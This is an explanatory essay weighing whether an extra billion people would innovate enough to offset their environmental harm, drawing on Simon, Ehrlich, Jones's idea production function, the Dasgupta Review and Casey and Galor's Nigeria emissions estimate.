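# Whether a larger human population produces enough extra innovation to justify its environmental costs

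## What is being asked, and the background to it

Additional people affect everyone else in at least two ways: some make discoveries that others can use, and all add to pollution and to the demand for land and resources. The dispute is about how these effects balance, for example whether a billion more people would invent enough to leave others better off despite the pollution they add.

Three answers have serious defenders. The economist Julian Simon and his followers argue that the extra innovation outweighs the environmental damage. The biologist Paul Ehrlich and many ecological economists argue the opposite. Others think arguing about births is misguided, because schooling, research jobs and migration could lead to far more innovation among people already alive.

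Some arithmetic shows the scale of the problem. Kruse-Andersen (2019), in *Directed Technical Change, Environmental Sustainability, and Population Growth*, splits the world's carbon dioxide emissions into three factors:

emissions = (emissions ÷ GDP) × (GDP ÷ population) × population

The first factor is emissions intensity, the greenhouse gas emitted per unit of output. The last is population, now roughly 8.2 billion, so another billion people would raise it by 12%. If nothing else changed, emissions would also rise by 12%. To return total emissions to their original level, the additional people's ideas would have to cut emissions per person by about 11%.

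A larger population does not have to leave the environment cleaner to justify its environmental costs. An extra billion people could make the atmosphere dirtier and still leave others better off, if the new medicines and cheaper goods were worth more to them than the damage. Simon made this broader claim, while Kruse-Andersen asks only whether emissions end up higher or lower. The two questions are easy to confuse, and much of the evidence about emissions only partly answers the broader one.

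### Non-rival ideas, externalities and parents

Something is non-rival if one person can use it without leaving less for anyone else. The recipe for a vaccine is non-rival, whereas a dose is rival because giving it to one child means another can't have it. Finding the recipe costs the same whether it benefits a million people or eight billion, so the value of a discovery grows with the number of users while its cost does not. Land is rival, since more users means less for each, and so for practical purposes is the atmosphere's capacity to absorb carbon dioxide without dangerous warming.

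An externality is a benefit or harm to others, from someone's existence or actions, that no price or payment reflects. Most of what a person does in the economy is not an externality. A plumber's customers, for example, pay for their working pipes. Inventions do create externalities, because patents return only part of the gain to the inventor, and only for a limited time. The rest goes to strangers, many of whom live long after the inventor's death. Emissions are a harmful externality, because the person who burns fuel pays for the fuel but mostly not for the warming it causes.

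A couple deciding whether to have a third child weighs the cost of a larger home, the hours of care, perhaps a lost promotion, and the pleasure of having the child. Some couples also worry about the climate. But parents don't pay for the child's lifetime emissions and aren't paid for the child's expected contribution to medicine, so self-interest gives them no reason to count either. They will tend to have fewer children than would be best for everyone else if the benefit to strangers is larger than the harm, and more if it is smaller. We therefore can't tell which is larger from the number of children people choose to have.

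The economy does not correct the size of the population either. When wheat runs short, its price rises and farmers plant more, but nothing comparable happens with children. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) write in *Terra Incognita*, a survey of the economics of falling fertility, that "nothing in an economy pushes fertility back to 2.1", the usual figure for the number of births per woman that keeps a population steady.

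How much an extra person harms others depends partly on environmental policy. If a carbon tax equalled the damage from each tonne emitted, people would pay for the warming they cause, and that part of the externality would disappear.

### Three meanings of "justify"

Even if we knew every effect of an extra billion people, people could still disagree about whether the innovation "justifies" the environmental harm, because they use the word in three senses.

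One test is whether the average person would live better in the larger population, after counting environmental damage. This is the most common test in growth economics, but the average can fall even when no one has lost anything. If an extra billion people earned half the present average income and did not affect anyone else, the average would fall by about 5%.

*External benefits greater than external costs.* This test, the one in the question above, counts only the newcomers' effects on other people. Its result can differ from that of a test based on average income. In the example just given, average income would still fall even if everyone else gained 1% from the newcomers' ideas. Passing the test also doesn't mean that everyone gains. The benefits might go mainly to hospital patients in rich countries and the costs to farmers on a flooding coast.

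If the question is read as being about total wellbeing, the additional people's own lives count as part of the benefit. Someone who accepts this reading could agree with Ehrlich about every environmental fact and still favour the larger population, provided the additional lives were good. Whether adding a good life makes the world better is a question for moral philosophy, and more data on patents or emissions won't resolve it.

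Most of the dispute concerns the first two senses. Simon and Ehrlich argued about whether people would be richer, healthier and better fed, which doesn't require a theory of the value of new lives.

In any of the three senses, the question covers only some of the effects of a larger population. Additional workers also help pay for pensions and existing government debt, so comparing innovation with environmental damage cannot settle whether a larger population is better overall.

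### Size, growth and age structure

Arguments about population often confuse three quantities. Population size is the number of people alive at a given date. Population growth is the change in that number per year. Age structure is how the population divides into young, working-age and old people. DataReportal's *Digital 2026*, drawing on UN figures, puts the size at 8.25 billion in October 2025 and the growth over the preceding year at 69 million, or 0.8%. Growth was about 1.2% a year at the start of the 2000s.

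Japan's strained pensions and emptying schools come from having an old and shrinking population, not a small one. The country has well over 100 million people, so these problems don't show what happens when a country has too few, though commentators sometimes present them that way. Small countries also provide little evidence about how population size affects innovation, because they can use ideas from elsewhere. Iceland, for example, uses antibiotics that no Icelander discovered, so the population size that matters for innovation is closer to that of the whole world than to that of any one country.

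The same confusion can also make the case for a smaller population look stronger than it is. When fertility starts to fall from a high level, the share of people of working age rises at first. The UN Population Division notes that this may speed up growth in income per person, an effect called the demographic dividend. A country can therefore grow richer for decades while its families shrink. But the dividend comes from a temporary change in age structure, so it provides little evidence about whether a permanently smaller population would invent less.

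### World population in late 2026

The human population became large only recently. According to a Literary Hub excerpt from *After the Spike*, a book by the economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso, there were about 5 million people ten thousand years ago and a quarter of a billion a thousand years ago, and the population reached one billion only about two centuries ago. The United Nations (2024) put it at 8.2 billion in 2024. By July 2026 the UN estimate was about 8.3 billion, according to dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst* (2026).

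Global fertility has fallen to roughly replacement level, the number of births per woman at which each generation replaces itself. That level is about 2.1 in a rich country. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick put it nearer 2.2 for the world as a whole, because more children die young in poor countries and some countries have an unusual ratio of boys to girls at birth. The news summary *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time* compares their estimate of actual fertility in 2026, at most 2.19, with the UN's 2.23. Their estimate would put the world just below replacement, and the UN's would put it just above.

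That gap matters little and may well be smaller than the error in the statistics. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick warn against treating 2026 as the exact year of the crossing, and Fernández-Villaverde told Thompson, in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*, that it probably came in 2023. Part of the apparent disagreement with the UN also comes from how replacement is defined. Vision of Humanity reports that the UN expects world fertility to fall below replacement by 2050, but that date uses a threshold of 2.1. The UN's own figure is already within a few hundredths of a threshold of 2.2.

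Forecasts of future population differ far more. A population keeps growing for some time after fertility drops below replacement, because the large generations born in past decades are now having children. Demographers call this population momentum. How long the growth lasts depends on how fast fertility keeps falling. The US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives the latest and highest peak of the projections below.

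| Projection | Peak population | Year of peak |
|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau | 10.6 billion | 2092 |
| United Nations, medium scenario | 10.29 billion | 2084 |
| Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick | about 9 billion | about 2056 |
| United Nations, low scenario | 8.95 billion | 2053 |

Two economists' central population forecast is close to the UN's low projection. They base it on recent births. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports that 37 countries recorded about 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3%. The steepest declines are in low- and middle-income countries, which forecasters had relied on to keep the world average up. Thailand's fertility in 2025 was about 0.87 and Colombia's about 1.01. The UN's own projection for 2100 is now 700 million lower than it was a decade earlier.

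O'Sullivan (2023), in *Demographic Delusions*, argued instead that world population was growing faster than most projections and that this endangered plans for a sustainable future. Birth counts since then suggest slower growth than projected, but they cover a limited set of countries, and the figures for parts of Africa are uncertain. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick suspect that births there are overcounted, which would make the true number lower still. The UN's medium scenario now seems more likely to be too high than too low, but nobody should be confident about the date of the population peak to within a decade.

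### Slower decline or endless growth

An "extra billion" people is less than the gap between the UN's projected population peak and that of Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, which is about 1.3 billion. Hardly anyone now expects endless growth, so the realistic alternative to a smaller population is one that peaks somewhat higher and then levels off.

Researchers therefore usually compare a depopulation path, where fertility stays below replacement and the population keeps falling, with a stabilization path, where fertility returns to replacement and the population levels off. In *Long-term population projections*, Spears, Vyas and colleagues (2023) observed that few projections ran past 2100 and that none had quantified a recovery to replacement fertility. They supplied scenarios for both paths.

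If women average 1.5 births and replacement is 2.1, each generation is about 71% as large as the one before. After three generations, less than a century, the number of births falls to 36% of its starting level, and after ten to about 3%. Geruso and Spears (2023) warn that decline "may happen fast" once it starts, and that birth rates already normal in much of the world are low enough to cause it.

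Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's best guess is that fertility will recover only slightly on its own, as women who have postponed children eventually have them. They expect it to stay near 1 birth per woman in East Asia, and to be around 1.2 in Latin America and perhaps 1.5 in northern Europe, with only very religious societies holding at 1.8. They acknowledge that little is known about this, and that artificial intelligence or a change in the make-up of populations could make these forecasts wrong. Governments have had little success in steering fertility. Singapore, where fertility reached a record low of 0.87 in 2025, has committed close to S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood incentives for the 2026 financial year.

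Some countries' populations are still growing, and for some of them the older question remains urgent. The United Nations expects nine countries, among them Angola, Niger and Somalia, to double their populations between 2024 and 2054. It also counts 63 countries and areas whose populations have already peaked. Li Junhua, the UN official responsible for economic and social affairs, called the earlier and lower peak in world population "a hopeful sign" because it could ease pressure on the environment. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, who consider a still earlier peak, foresee slow economic growth.

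### A short history of the argument

Both sides of the dispute are old. William Petty, an English pioneer of economic statistics, reasoned in 1682 that an ingenious and curious man is more likely to be found among four million people than among four hundred. Thomas Malthus made the opposing case in 1798, arguing that an unchecked population multiplies while its food supply grows only by steady additions, so more people eventually means more misery. Industrial growth then made Malthus look wrong for a long time. In 1960 the economist Simon Kuznets revived Petty's argument, reasoning that a larger population with the same share of gifted people will contain more of them and add more to knowledge. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) brought back Malthus's fear, warning of imminent famine and adding a wider concern for the natural world. Julian Simon answered in books of 1977 and 1981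 that human minds are the most important resource.

Growth theorists turned Petty's remark into equations. Paul Romer built a theory of growth on non-rival ideas in 1990, and Michael Kremer (1993) and Charles Jones (1995) tied the pace of discovery to the number of people. Environmental economists mostly worked apart from them. As Kruse-Andersen points out, most climate-economy models took technical progress as given, while models in which policy steers research towards clean or dirty technology held population constant, so neither kind could be used to weigh an extra person's ideas against that person's emissions. His own model includes both a "neo-Malthusian effect", the added pollution from added production, and a "Simon effect", the added knowledge, which lowers emissions only if research is directed towards clean technology. In his results the neo-Malthusian effect is larger. But he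 was working from a UN forecast that population would grow by 48% between 2017 and 2100. The UN's current figures imply growth of about 24% between 2024 and 2100, and Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect the world's population to be shrinking well before then.

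## The case that more people produce more ideas

Julian Simon, for whom Kruse-Andersen named the "Simon effect", at first opposed population growth, which he considered one of the two great threats to humanity, along with war. Around 1969 he visited the US government's foreign aid agency near Washington to discuss a project for lowering birth rates in poor countries. On a walk before the meeting, he saw a road sign for the Iwo Jima Memorial. He remembered a eulogy in which a Jewish chaplain asked how many of the dead from that battle would have been "a Mozart or a Michelangelo or an Einstein". Simon then asked himself what business he had helping to prevent the births of people who might turn out the same way, or who might simply enjoy their lives.

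Simon credited statistics with changing his mind. Bradley (2014), in *More People, Greater Wealth, More Resources, Healthier Environment*, reprints a 1994 essay in which Simon cites a dozen studies, the first from 1967. None found that countries with faster population growth had slower economic growth. That counts against the belief that population growth makes countries poor, but it doesn't show that extra people produce useful ideas. Countries use each other's ideas, so comparing them can't detect a gain they all share.

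### Minds and shortages

Simon's main claim in *Population's Effects on Technology and Productivity*, a chapter of the second edition of *The Ultimate Resource*, is that the most important economic effect of additional people is their contribution to useful knowledge. He says this contribution outweighs all the costs they bring in the long run.

Simon argues that buildings and machines can't be the main reason rich countries are rich, because West Germany and Japan regained high living standards soon after the Second World War had destroyed much of their capital. The economists Robert Solow and Edward Denison, using different methods, each found that more capital and more labour left much of economic growth unexplained. Simon attributes the rest to better technology and organization. He reasons that these improvements come from human minds, so the amount of improvement must depend on how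 many minds there are.

The last step is the weakest, because Solow's and Denison's results show that knowledge matters a great deal but would look the same if a few thousand well-funded scientists had supplied all of it. Simon recognizes the obvious counterexample that China and India have had enormous populations for centuries without leading the world in technology. He answers that both were too poor to educate most of their people and, following David Hume, that despotic government held China back while competition among small states helped Europe. He also asks whether anyone would bet on Sweden or Holland, rather than Britain, Russia or even India, to make nuclear fusion practical. His claim is therefore about the effect of more people when schooling and institutions stay the same. That qualification is reasonable, but in making it he concedes that schooling and institutions can matter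 more than population size.

Simon also argues that shortages lead to innovation. More people with higher incomes use more of a resource, which raises its price. The high price attracts inventors and entrepreneurs, most of whom fail, until somebody finds a substitute that leaves everyone better off than before the shortage. His best example is lamp oil. The price of whale oil jumped in the 1840s, and the American Civil War pushed it higher. People tried oil from rapeseed, linseed and pine trees, then kerosene, and then Edwin Drake struck oil at Titusville, Pennsylvania. Within a few years there were hundreds of small refineries, and the price of whale oil fell from a peak of at least $2.50 around 1866 to well below a dollar.

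The whale-oil shortage raised prices, which made substitutes profitable, but nobody profits from relieving a shortage of clean air if polluters can use the air for free. Simon accepted this principle and wanted governments to set rules that make people pay for the harm they do to others. Without such rules, the lamp-oil story gives little reason to expect that extra people will come up with the ideas that undo their own emissions.

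He also accepted that additional people are a burden at first, because babies need diapers and then schools for years before they produce anything. He disagreed with Ehrlich about what happens after that.

### Geniuses, ordinary researchers, specialists and markets

Crawford (2024), who writes about the history of progress, makes a similar case but rejects the view that a world improves simply by containing more total happiness. He gives what he calls selfish reasons for wanting a larger population, arguing that it would be better for each person already in it.

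His simplest reason is that more people means more exceptional people. If a genius is someone with one-in-a-million intelligence, every extra billion people includes another thousand geniuses. Roughly 8,250 are alive already, and by this definition their number grows by the same percentage as the population. But the extra thousand might not learn to read, or might not discover anything that the other 8,250 would have missed.

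Other defenders of larger populations put little weight on geniuses. Dean Spears told Mounk, in *Dean Spears & Michael Geruso on Why We Need More People*, that innovation "really isn't about geniuses" and comes from people building on one another's work. *After the Spike*, his book with Geruso, argues that progress would depend on the number of people even if everyone were equally talented. One of its examples is kangaroo mother care, in which a parent holds an underweight newborn against the skin. It began in Colombia in 1978, many people refined it over the following decades, and it now saves babies in India.

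Simon had gone further and counted people with no scientific training as sources of new ideas. He mentions a taxi dispatcher who finds a better way to deploy ten cabs, and two men in Illinois who motorized a hand-cranked drywall lift. If such inventions make up much of progress, almost any additional worker may contribute, whereas discoveries that need a doctorate depend on how many people get one.

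A larger population also allows researchers to specialize more narrowly. Crawford points out that Newton could make major contributions to both gravitation and optics because people were still working out the basics of each. A physicist today may spend a whole career on nuclear astrophysics. Geruso gives the example of the mRNA vaccines against Covid-19, which combined decades of work in several countries and disciplines and which no single person could have developed. A smaller population could still fill all the specialties if it put a larger share of its people into research, but it would have fewer people left for everything else.

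Finally, larger markets make more research worth paying for. Suppose a hypothetical drug costs $1 billion to develop and earns $500 per patient, so the company needs two million patients to break even. If one person in 4,000 has the disease, a world of eight billion people has just enough patients, but in a world of four billion nobody would develop the drug. The same reasoning explains Crawford's example of the threshing machine, which was too hard for a craftsman serving one town to make but became profitable once a manufacturer could sell to a whole region.

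The market argument depends on the number of customers who can pay. Crawford borrows an example from the economist Alex Tabarrok, who notes that the market for cancer drugs grows as India and China get richer. That growth requires no extra births, so the market argument supports ending poverty as much as it supports a larger population.

### How large a population these arguments favour

Crawford thinks the ideal population is "ever larger". Geruso told Mounk that he and Spears instead want the population to stabilize, and that they don't specify a level. Any stable population, whether of one billion or ten, needs replacement fertility, so people who disagree about the ideal size disagree only about when birth rates should return to replacement.

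*After the Spike* mainly argues against a population that keeps shrinking, which makes it easier to defend but less useful for deciding whether an extra billion people would be worth their environmental costs. Spears supports the argument by asking what we would know today if the population had stayed at one billion, its level two centuries ago. It seems unlikely that we would have cancer drug trials, antibiotics and computer chips of the same standard. Mounk reasonably objected that an affluent world of two billion might discover nearly as much as one of ten billion, because talented people would face less competition and could contribute to more fields. Geruso replied that discoveries now take larger teams than they did in Newton's day. We need an equation to work out how much the two worlds would differ in what they discover.

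### The idea production function

Growth economists summarize the argument in an idea production function, an equation that gives the growth of productivity from the number of researchers and the ideas they already have. The version here follows Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, with the share of researchers written out separately:

growth rate of A = α × (sN)^λ × A^(−β)

- A is productivity, the output obtained from given labour and capital. In Jones's simplest model, which has no land or machinery, income per person rises in step with it.
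- N is the number of people, and s is the share of them who do research, so sN is the number of researchers. Jones leaves out s because in his model everyone may have ideas while working, like Simon's taxi dispatcher.
- α is how productive research is in general, for example because of good laboratories or easy communication.
- λ is the duplication parameter. If it equals 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much. If it is below 1, they partly repeat each other's work.
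- β is the difficulty parameter. The larger it is, the harder each further percentage gain becomes as productivity rises.

With λ = 1 and β = 3.1, values close to some published estimates, a world twice as productive as today's would need about 8.6 times as many researchers to keep productivity growing at the same percentage rate. Economists describe this as ideas getting harder to find.

Productivity can grow at a steady rate only if the right-hand side of the equation stays constant. Suppose population grows at n% a year, productivity grows at g% a year, and the share of researchers doesn't change. Then (sN)^λ grows at about λn% a year and A^β at about βg%. The two must grow equally fast to cancel out, so λn = βg, and therefore

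g = (λ/β) × n

With the values above, population growth of 1% a year supports productivity growth of about 0.32% a year. If the population stops growing, steady growth in this sense eventually stops too.

The equation also shows how productivity depends on population size. Rearranging it with a little calculus shows that A^β rises by αβ(sN)^λ each year, so A^β today equals its starting value plus everything researchers have contributed since. If one world has always had twice as many people as another, its researchers contribute 2^λ times as much in total. After enough time the starting value hardly matters, and productivity in the larger world is higher by a factor of 2^(λ/β). In general, productivity at a given late date is proportional to N^(λ/β), and λ/β is the population–productivity elasticity.

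For λ = 1 and β = 3.1, doubling the population multiplies productivity by 2^(1/3.1), or about 1.25. Everyone gains 25%, including the people who would have been alive anyway. An extra billion people would raise productivity by about 3.7%. Mounk's world of two billion would reach about 60% of the productivity of a world of ten billion. That is much worse than he suggested, but much better than one-fifth.

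These gains arrive slowly. Suppose productivity is growing at 1% a year and the number of researchers suddenly doubles. Productivity would be about 12% higher after 25 years than without the doubling, and about 20% higher after a century. In reality, the additional people would have to grow up before they could do research, while many of their needs for food, housing and energy would start at birth.

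Kremer (1993) notes that total research output rises with population even if each person's research productivity doesn't, because technology is non-rival, meaning that one person's use of it doesn't prevent another's.

### What happens if the population shrinks

Jones mainly studies what happens when N falls. At 1.5 births per woman, it falls by about 1% a year, according to figures Geruso gave Mounk. If that decline continues forever and λ = 1, researchers contribute a full year's worth of today's work in the first year, 99% of that in the second, about 98% in the third, and so on. These contributions add up to about 100 years of research at today's level. Productivity therefore levels off, and living standards stagnate while the population gradually vanishes. Jones calls this the Empty Planet result.

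His formula for the final level of productivity is

A\* = A₀ × (1 + βg₀/(λη))^(1/β)

where A₀ is productivity today, g₀ is its growth rate today and η is the rate at which the population shrinks. With g₀ and η both at 1%, Jones finds that income per person would end up 60–90% above today's, depending on the values of λ and β. If ideas did not get harder to find at all, so that β was zero, it would end up 170% higher, but it would still level off.

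The paths separate slowly under the same equation, with λ = 1, β = 3.1 and productivity initially growing at 1% a year. The figures are multiples of today's productivity.

| Years from now | Population grows 1% a year | Population stays constant | Population shrinks 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.81 | 1.58 | 1.42 |
| 200 | 2.66 | 1.89 | 1.52 |
| 500 | 7.22 | 2.47 | 1.57 |

After a century of decline there would be about three billion people, and a constant population would be about 11% more productive than the shrinking one. That is a real loss, but people in the shrinking world would still be richer than we are. The large differences come later. A constant population's living standards keep rising without limit, though more and more slowly, and Jones stresses that this makes a small population very different from a shrinking one.

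The first column looks best, but it would require about 1.2 trillion people after 500 years. The equation gives steady exponential growth only if the population also grows exponentially, which cannot continue for long on one planet. This problem applies most directly to Crawford's preference for an ever-larger population. The stable population that Spears and Geruso favour avoids it, but growth then becomes slower and slower.

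More schooling could make up for fewer people for a while, but Jones thinks it very unlikely that it could do so forever. Sixteen years of schooling can give each generation a high level of skill. For skill to keep growing exponentially, each generation would have to get more out of the same sixteen years than the one before, and Jones knows of no evidence that this happens. The share of people who do research can't rise forever either, since it can't exceed 100%.

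But such temporary sources of growth account for about 1.7 percentage points of the 2% annual growth in the United States since the 1950s, according to an estimate that Leopold Aschenbrenner highlights in *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers*. The same post mentions that slower population growth could be offset by bringing in talented people whom poverty or discrimination has kept out of research, or by artificial intelligence that helps or replaces human researchers. If AI did most research, the supply of ideas would no longer depend much on the number of births. Kenny (2023), in *The Ultimate Resource is Peaking*, shares Simon's worry about a shortage of innovators but concludes that the world needs far less discrimination in who gets the chance to innovate.

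Jones also lets parents in his model choose how many children to have. Like real parents, they don't consider how their children's ideas would benefit strangers, so they have fewer children than would be best for society. A planner who counted that benefit would normally choose more births. But Jones finds that if a society waits too long to act, even the planner may accept a shrinking population, because by then new ideas are so few compared with the existing stock that one more person adds almost nothing to anyone's income.

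This result is little help in judging whether extra births are worth their environmental costs, because the model contains no pollution. Jones mentions that in other models based on ideas, the best birth rate can be lower than the one parents choose. He also leaves out land and natural resources, and defends this by asking whether a single Robinson Crusoe with the whole earth to herself would be extremely rich. She would not, but her case is weak evidence about whether five billion people would live better than ten billion on the same land. Eden and Kuruc consider the strain on resources and the benefits of shared knowledge together in *The long run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*.

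### Head count and communication

The writer Matt Ridley, an admirer of Simon, ended a lecture in Simon's honour by disagreeing with him. Ridley said that what matters is how well people communicate, not how many there are. He argued that trade and exchange let people combine their ideas, and that the lonely genius is a myth. The economist Bryan Caplan quoted the lecture on Econlib in 2012 and replied that population and communication both matter. Two people connected by Skype wouldn't invent much, he wrote, and neither would a trillion people in solitary confinement. Caplan added that if ideas come from people meeting, creativity should rise more than proportionally with population.

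Caplan is right that a larger population and better communication complement each other. In the idea production function, α multiplies the contribution of researchers, so better communication, which raises α, makes each additional researcher more valuable. With λ = 1, doubling either α or N has the same long-run effect, a 25% gain when β is 3.1. His further point is less secure, because although doubling the population roughly quadruples the number of possible pairs of people, a scientist can read only so many papers and work with only so many colleagues.

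Ridley's remark about geniuses is also a poor criticism of Simon, whose chapter includes many people like the taxi dispatcher. In the comments under Caplan's post, Ridley described a man he knew who could mend almost anything but could never pass an exam, and Simon would have counted that man as an inventor too.

Ridley's better evidence is that small places, such as Athens, Genoa and Holland, have often led the world. He also pointed out that Britain had less than half of France's population when it began to industrialize. Another commenter, Nathan Smith, answered that such places depended on much larger populations, since they attracted migrants from a wide area and the Dutch spice trade could not have thrived if only the Dutch had bought spices.

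In the same comments, Ridley accepted that 10,000 people are a lot better than 5,000, but was not convinced that a billion are better than 500 million. In terms of the equation, he suspects that λ falls towards zero once a population is large enough, with additional researchers merely repeating what others are doing. If he is right, an extra billion people today would add almost nothing to the world's ideas. But the small places he named had far fewer than 500 million people, so they are not evidence for or against his view.

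## The case that extra people harm the environment more than their ideas repair

Even if additional researchers keep making discoveries, these may come too late to prevent environmental damage or may be unrelated to it. People who want a smaller population argue that this benefit is uncertain while the harm from extra people is nearly certain, with much of it falling on air, oceans and wild habitats that most users can damage without paying.

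Paul Ehrlich did more than anyone to popularize this view. He died in March 2026, and Dorling (2026), in *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary*, credits him with alerting the public to the depletion of resources and the decline of the natural systems that support humanity. Dorling also thinks that Ehrlich overemphasized population and so influenced oppressive policies. Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, is harsher and points out that Ehrlich wanted to press India into sterilizing men who already had several children. The huge famines he predicted for the 1970s didn't happen. His record is a good reason to distrust his forecasts about food and to reject his policies, but it isn't evidence about whether extra people damage the climate or wild habitats.

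Present-day advocates of a smaller population mostly reject coercion. Nandita Bajaj, who runs the advocacy group Population Balance, wants governments to accept falling birth rates, give women more control over whether they have children, and redesign economies for "equity and ecological survival". In *The most appropriate response to falling birthrates*, Bajaj (2026) calls paying people to have babies a waste of money.

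### Natural capital

Herman Daly, one of the founders of ecological economics, argued that the economy is part of a finite natural world and can grow too large for it. He often used fishing as an example. When boats were few and fish were plentiful, another boat meant a larger catch. Now the number of fish limits the catch, and another boat mostly takes fish that someone else would have caught. A better trawler design doesn't help much, and may deplete the fish faster.

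Partha Dasgupta, a Cambridge economist, put a similar argument into symbols in his 2021 review of the economics of biodiversity for the British Treasury. People run down nature whenever

N × y ÷ α > G(S)

Humanity's yearly demand on nature equals the number of people times output per person, divided by the output people get from each unit of nature's goods and services. If that demand stays above what nature regenerates each year, the stock of natural assets such as forests, fish and soils shrinks, and a badly depleted stock also regenerates more slowly. Ideas can help by raising the output people get from each unit of what nature provides. But they also raise output per person, and if the two rise by the same percentage, each person demands as much from nature as before.

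The Dasgupta Review estimated that natural capital per person fell by nearly 40% between 1992 and 2014, while buildings, machines and other produced capital per person doubled. World population grew by about a third over those years, so dividing an unchanged stock among more people would alone have caused a 25% fall. The remaining decline implies that the total stock also shrank by about a fifth. These figures are rough because estimating them requires putting a money value on things that nobody buys or sells.

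Innovation may speed up the decline. *Exploring the conditions for sustainability with open-ended innovation* (Princepe, Quiñinao and colleagues, 2025) models a world where new technologies arrive at random. Each technology employs people, uses up some of the environment and allows the population to grow. The outcome depends on how much technologies add to the population relative to how productive they make workers. If this ratio is below two-thirds, new technologies displace old ones, the population levels off and the environment recovers. If it is between two-thirds and one, old and new technologies accumulate, the population keeps growing and the environment collapses. The harm each technology does affects the state of the environment but not which of the two outcomes occurs. The model is abstract, and its bad outcome requires technology to keep increasing the population. That is hard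 to reconcile with the falling birth rates of rich countries, which the paper places in the range where the environment recovers.

The loss of wild species is probably the best example for this side of the argument. In *Why is it so Hard to Talk About Population* (Prickly Paradigm Press), Naomi Oreskes recalls avoiding the subject of population for years in her climate change lectures, because rich countries with low birth rates had caused most of the warming. She changed her mind after thinking about biodiversity. People destroy habitats mainly by moving into them, she argues, and population pressure in poorer countries is one of the reasons. New ideas can protect habitats, for instance by raising crop yields so that farmers can feed more people from the same fields. But landowners have little reason to leave the spared land wild unless someone pays them to or the law requires it.

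### The Simon–Ehrlich bet

In 1980 Julian Simon offered to bet that raw materials would become cheaper. Ehrlich and two colleagues accepted and chose $200 worth each of chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. If the bundle's inflation-adjusted price had risen by 1990, Simon would pay them the difference, and if it had fallen, they would pay him. World population grew by more than 800 million during the decade, yet all five metals became cheaper in real terms, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

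Simon was partly lucky to win his bet with Ehrlich, because metal prices were high in 1980 and Ehrlich would have won over many other ten-year periods. But even a steady fall in metal prices over a century would be weak evidence about the environment. A shortage of copper raises its price, but in most of the world the price of using the atmosphere would stay near zero however badly people damaged it. The price of copper also leaves out most of the pollution from mining and smelting, so copper can become cheaper while the harm from producing it grows.

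Kerosene ended the shortage of lamp oil, an example Simon himself used, but it didn't save the whales. Whalers killed far more whales in the twentieth century than in the nineteenth, using faster ships and explosive harpoons.

In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a second bet, on fifteen trends that included global temperature and the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. Simon declined and offered to bet on measures of human welfare instead, which was consistent with his long-held claim that people would be better off. He may well have been right about that while Ehrlich was right about temperature and carbon dioxide.

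### The emissions identity

Arguments about population and climate usually start from the identity introduced earlier, emissions = emissions intensity × output per person × population. In the 1970s, Ehrlich and the physicist John Holdren popularized a general version, now known as IPAT, in which impact equals population times affluence times technology. The figures below are round numbers for a world somewhat like ours.

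| | People | Output per person | CO₂ per dollar | Total CO₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 8 billion | $15,000 | 0.300 kg | 36.0 billion tonnes |
| A billion more people, nothing else changes | 9 billion | $15,000 | 0.300 kg | 40.5 billion tonnes |
| Their ideas also raise productivity | 9 billion | $15,585 | 0.300 kg | 42.1 billion tonnes |
| Clean ideas also cancel the increase | 9 billion | $15,585 | 0.257 kg | 36.0 billion tonnes |

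The third row uses the earlier population–productivity elasticity of 1/3.1, so the extra billion people eventually make everyone about 3.9% more productive. The extra income raises emissions further, so emissions intensity has to fall by 14% to return emissions to their starting level, instead of the 11% needed without that income. Innovation that raises productivity in general therefore can't replace innovation in clean technology.

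The identity is true by definition, because output and population cancel when you multiply the factors. It would hold whether extra people had no effect on technology or made it much cleaner. Inferring "12.5% more emissions" from "a billion more people" therefore assumes that the other factors stay the same, which Simon denied.

This problem affects some widely quoted figures. The Overpopulation Project's *Kohei Saito's Degrowth Manifesto* quotes the ecologist William Rees, who attributes about 80% of the growth in humanity's ecological footprint between 1961 and 2016 to population. The footprint is the area of productive land and sea needed to supply what people use and absorb their waste. The Global Footprint Network, which campaigns on the issue, likewise notes that consumption per person, measured this way, has changed little in most regions since 1961, while population has changed a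 lot. But average incomes rose greatly over that period, and the footprint per person stayed roughly level because people also learned to get more from each hectare. Rees's calculation lets these two large changes offset each other, so it attributes most of the growth to population. If a larger population helped to find the more efficient methods, some of the savings should be attributed to it as well.

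The harm also depends on how much the extra people emit, which an average doesn't show. Oreskes cites an estimate that the top 10% of emitters produced 48% of the world's emissions in 2019 and the bottom half produced 12%. An extra billion people would raise the emissions in the table by about 3% if they lived like the average person in the bottom half, and by 60% if they lived like the average person in the top 10%.

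Comparing countries can be even more misleading. Beulmann and Strulik observe in *The Fertility Transition and Directed Technical Change towards Green Growth* that higher fertility goes with lower carbon dioxide emissions, and more education with higher emissions. Poor countries have more children and burn less fuel, so the correlation doesn't show that having more children reduces emissions.

### Casey and Galor's estimate for Nigeria

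One way to avoid the identity's assumption is to estimate from data how emissions change with population. Casey and Galor (2017), in *Is faster economic growth compatible with reductions in carbon emissions*, did this using yearly figures for up to 156 countries between 1950 and 2010. They related growth in each country's emissions to growth in its population and income, and in their preferred version also accounted for age structure, urbanization and trade. A 1% larger population went with 1.44% higher emissions, while 1% higher income per person went with only 0.23% higher emissions.

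They then put these estimates into an existing economic model of Nigeria and compared the UN's medium and low fertility projections. Under the low projection, Nigeria's yearly emissions were 10% lower by 2055. By 2100, they were 35% lower and income per person was 15% higher. Income rose because parents with fewer children could work more and spend more on each child's schooling, and because each worker had more land and machinery.

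The 35% reduction, often quoted without context, applies only to Nigeria, which emits little per person. It compares two futures, so emissions could still be above today's level in both. It also depends on the surprising estimate that emissions rise more than proportionally with population, a result Casey and Galor say their regressions can't explain. If emissions rose only in proportion to population, the reduction would be roughly 25%.

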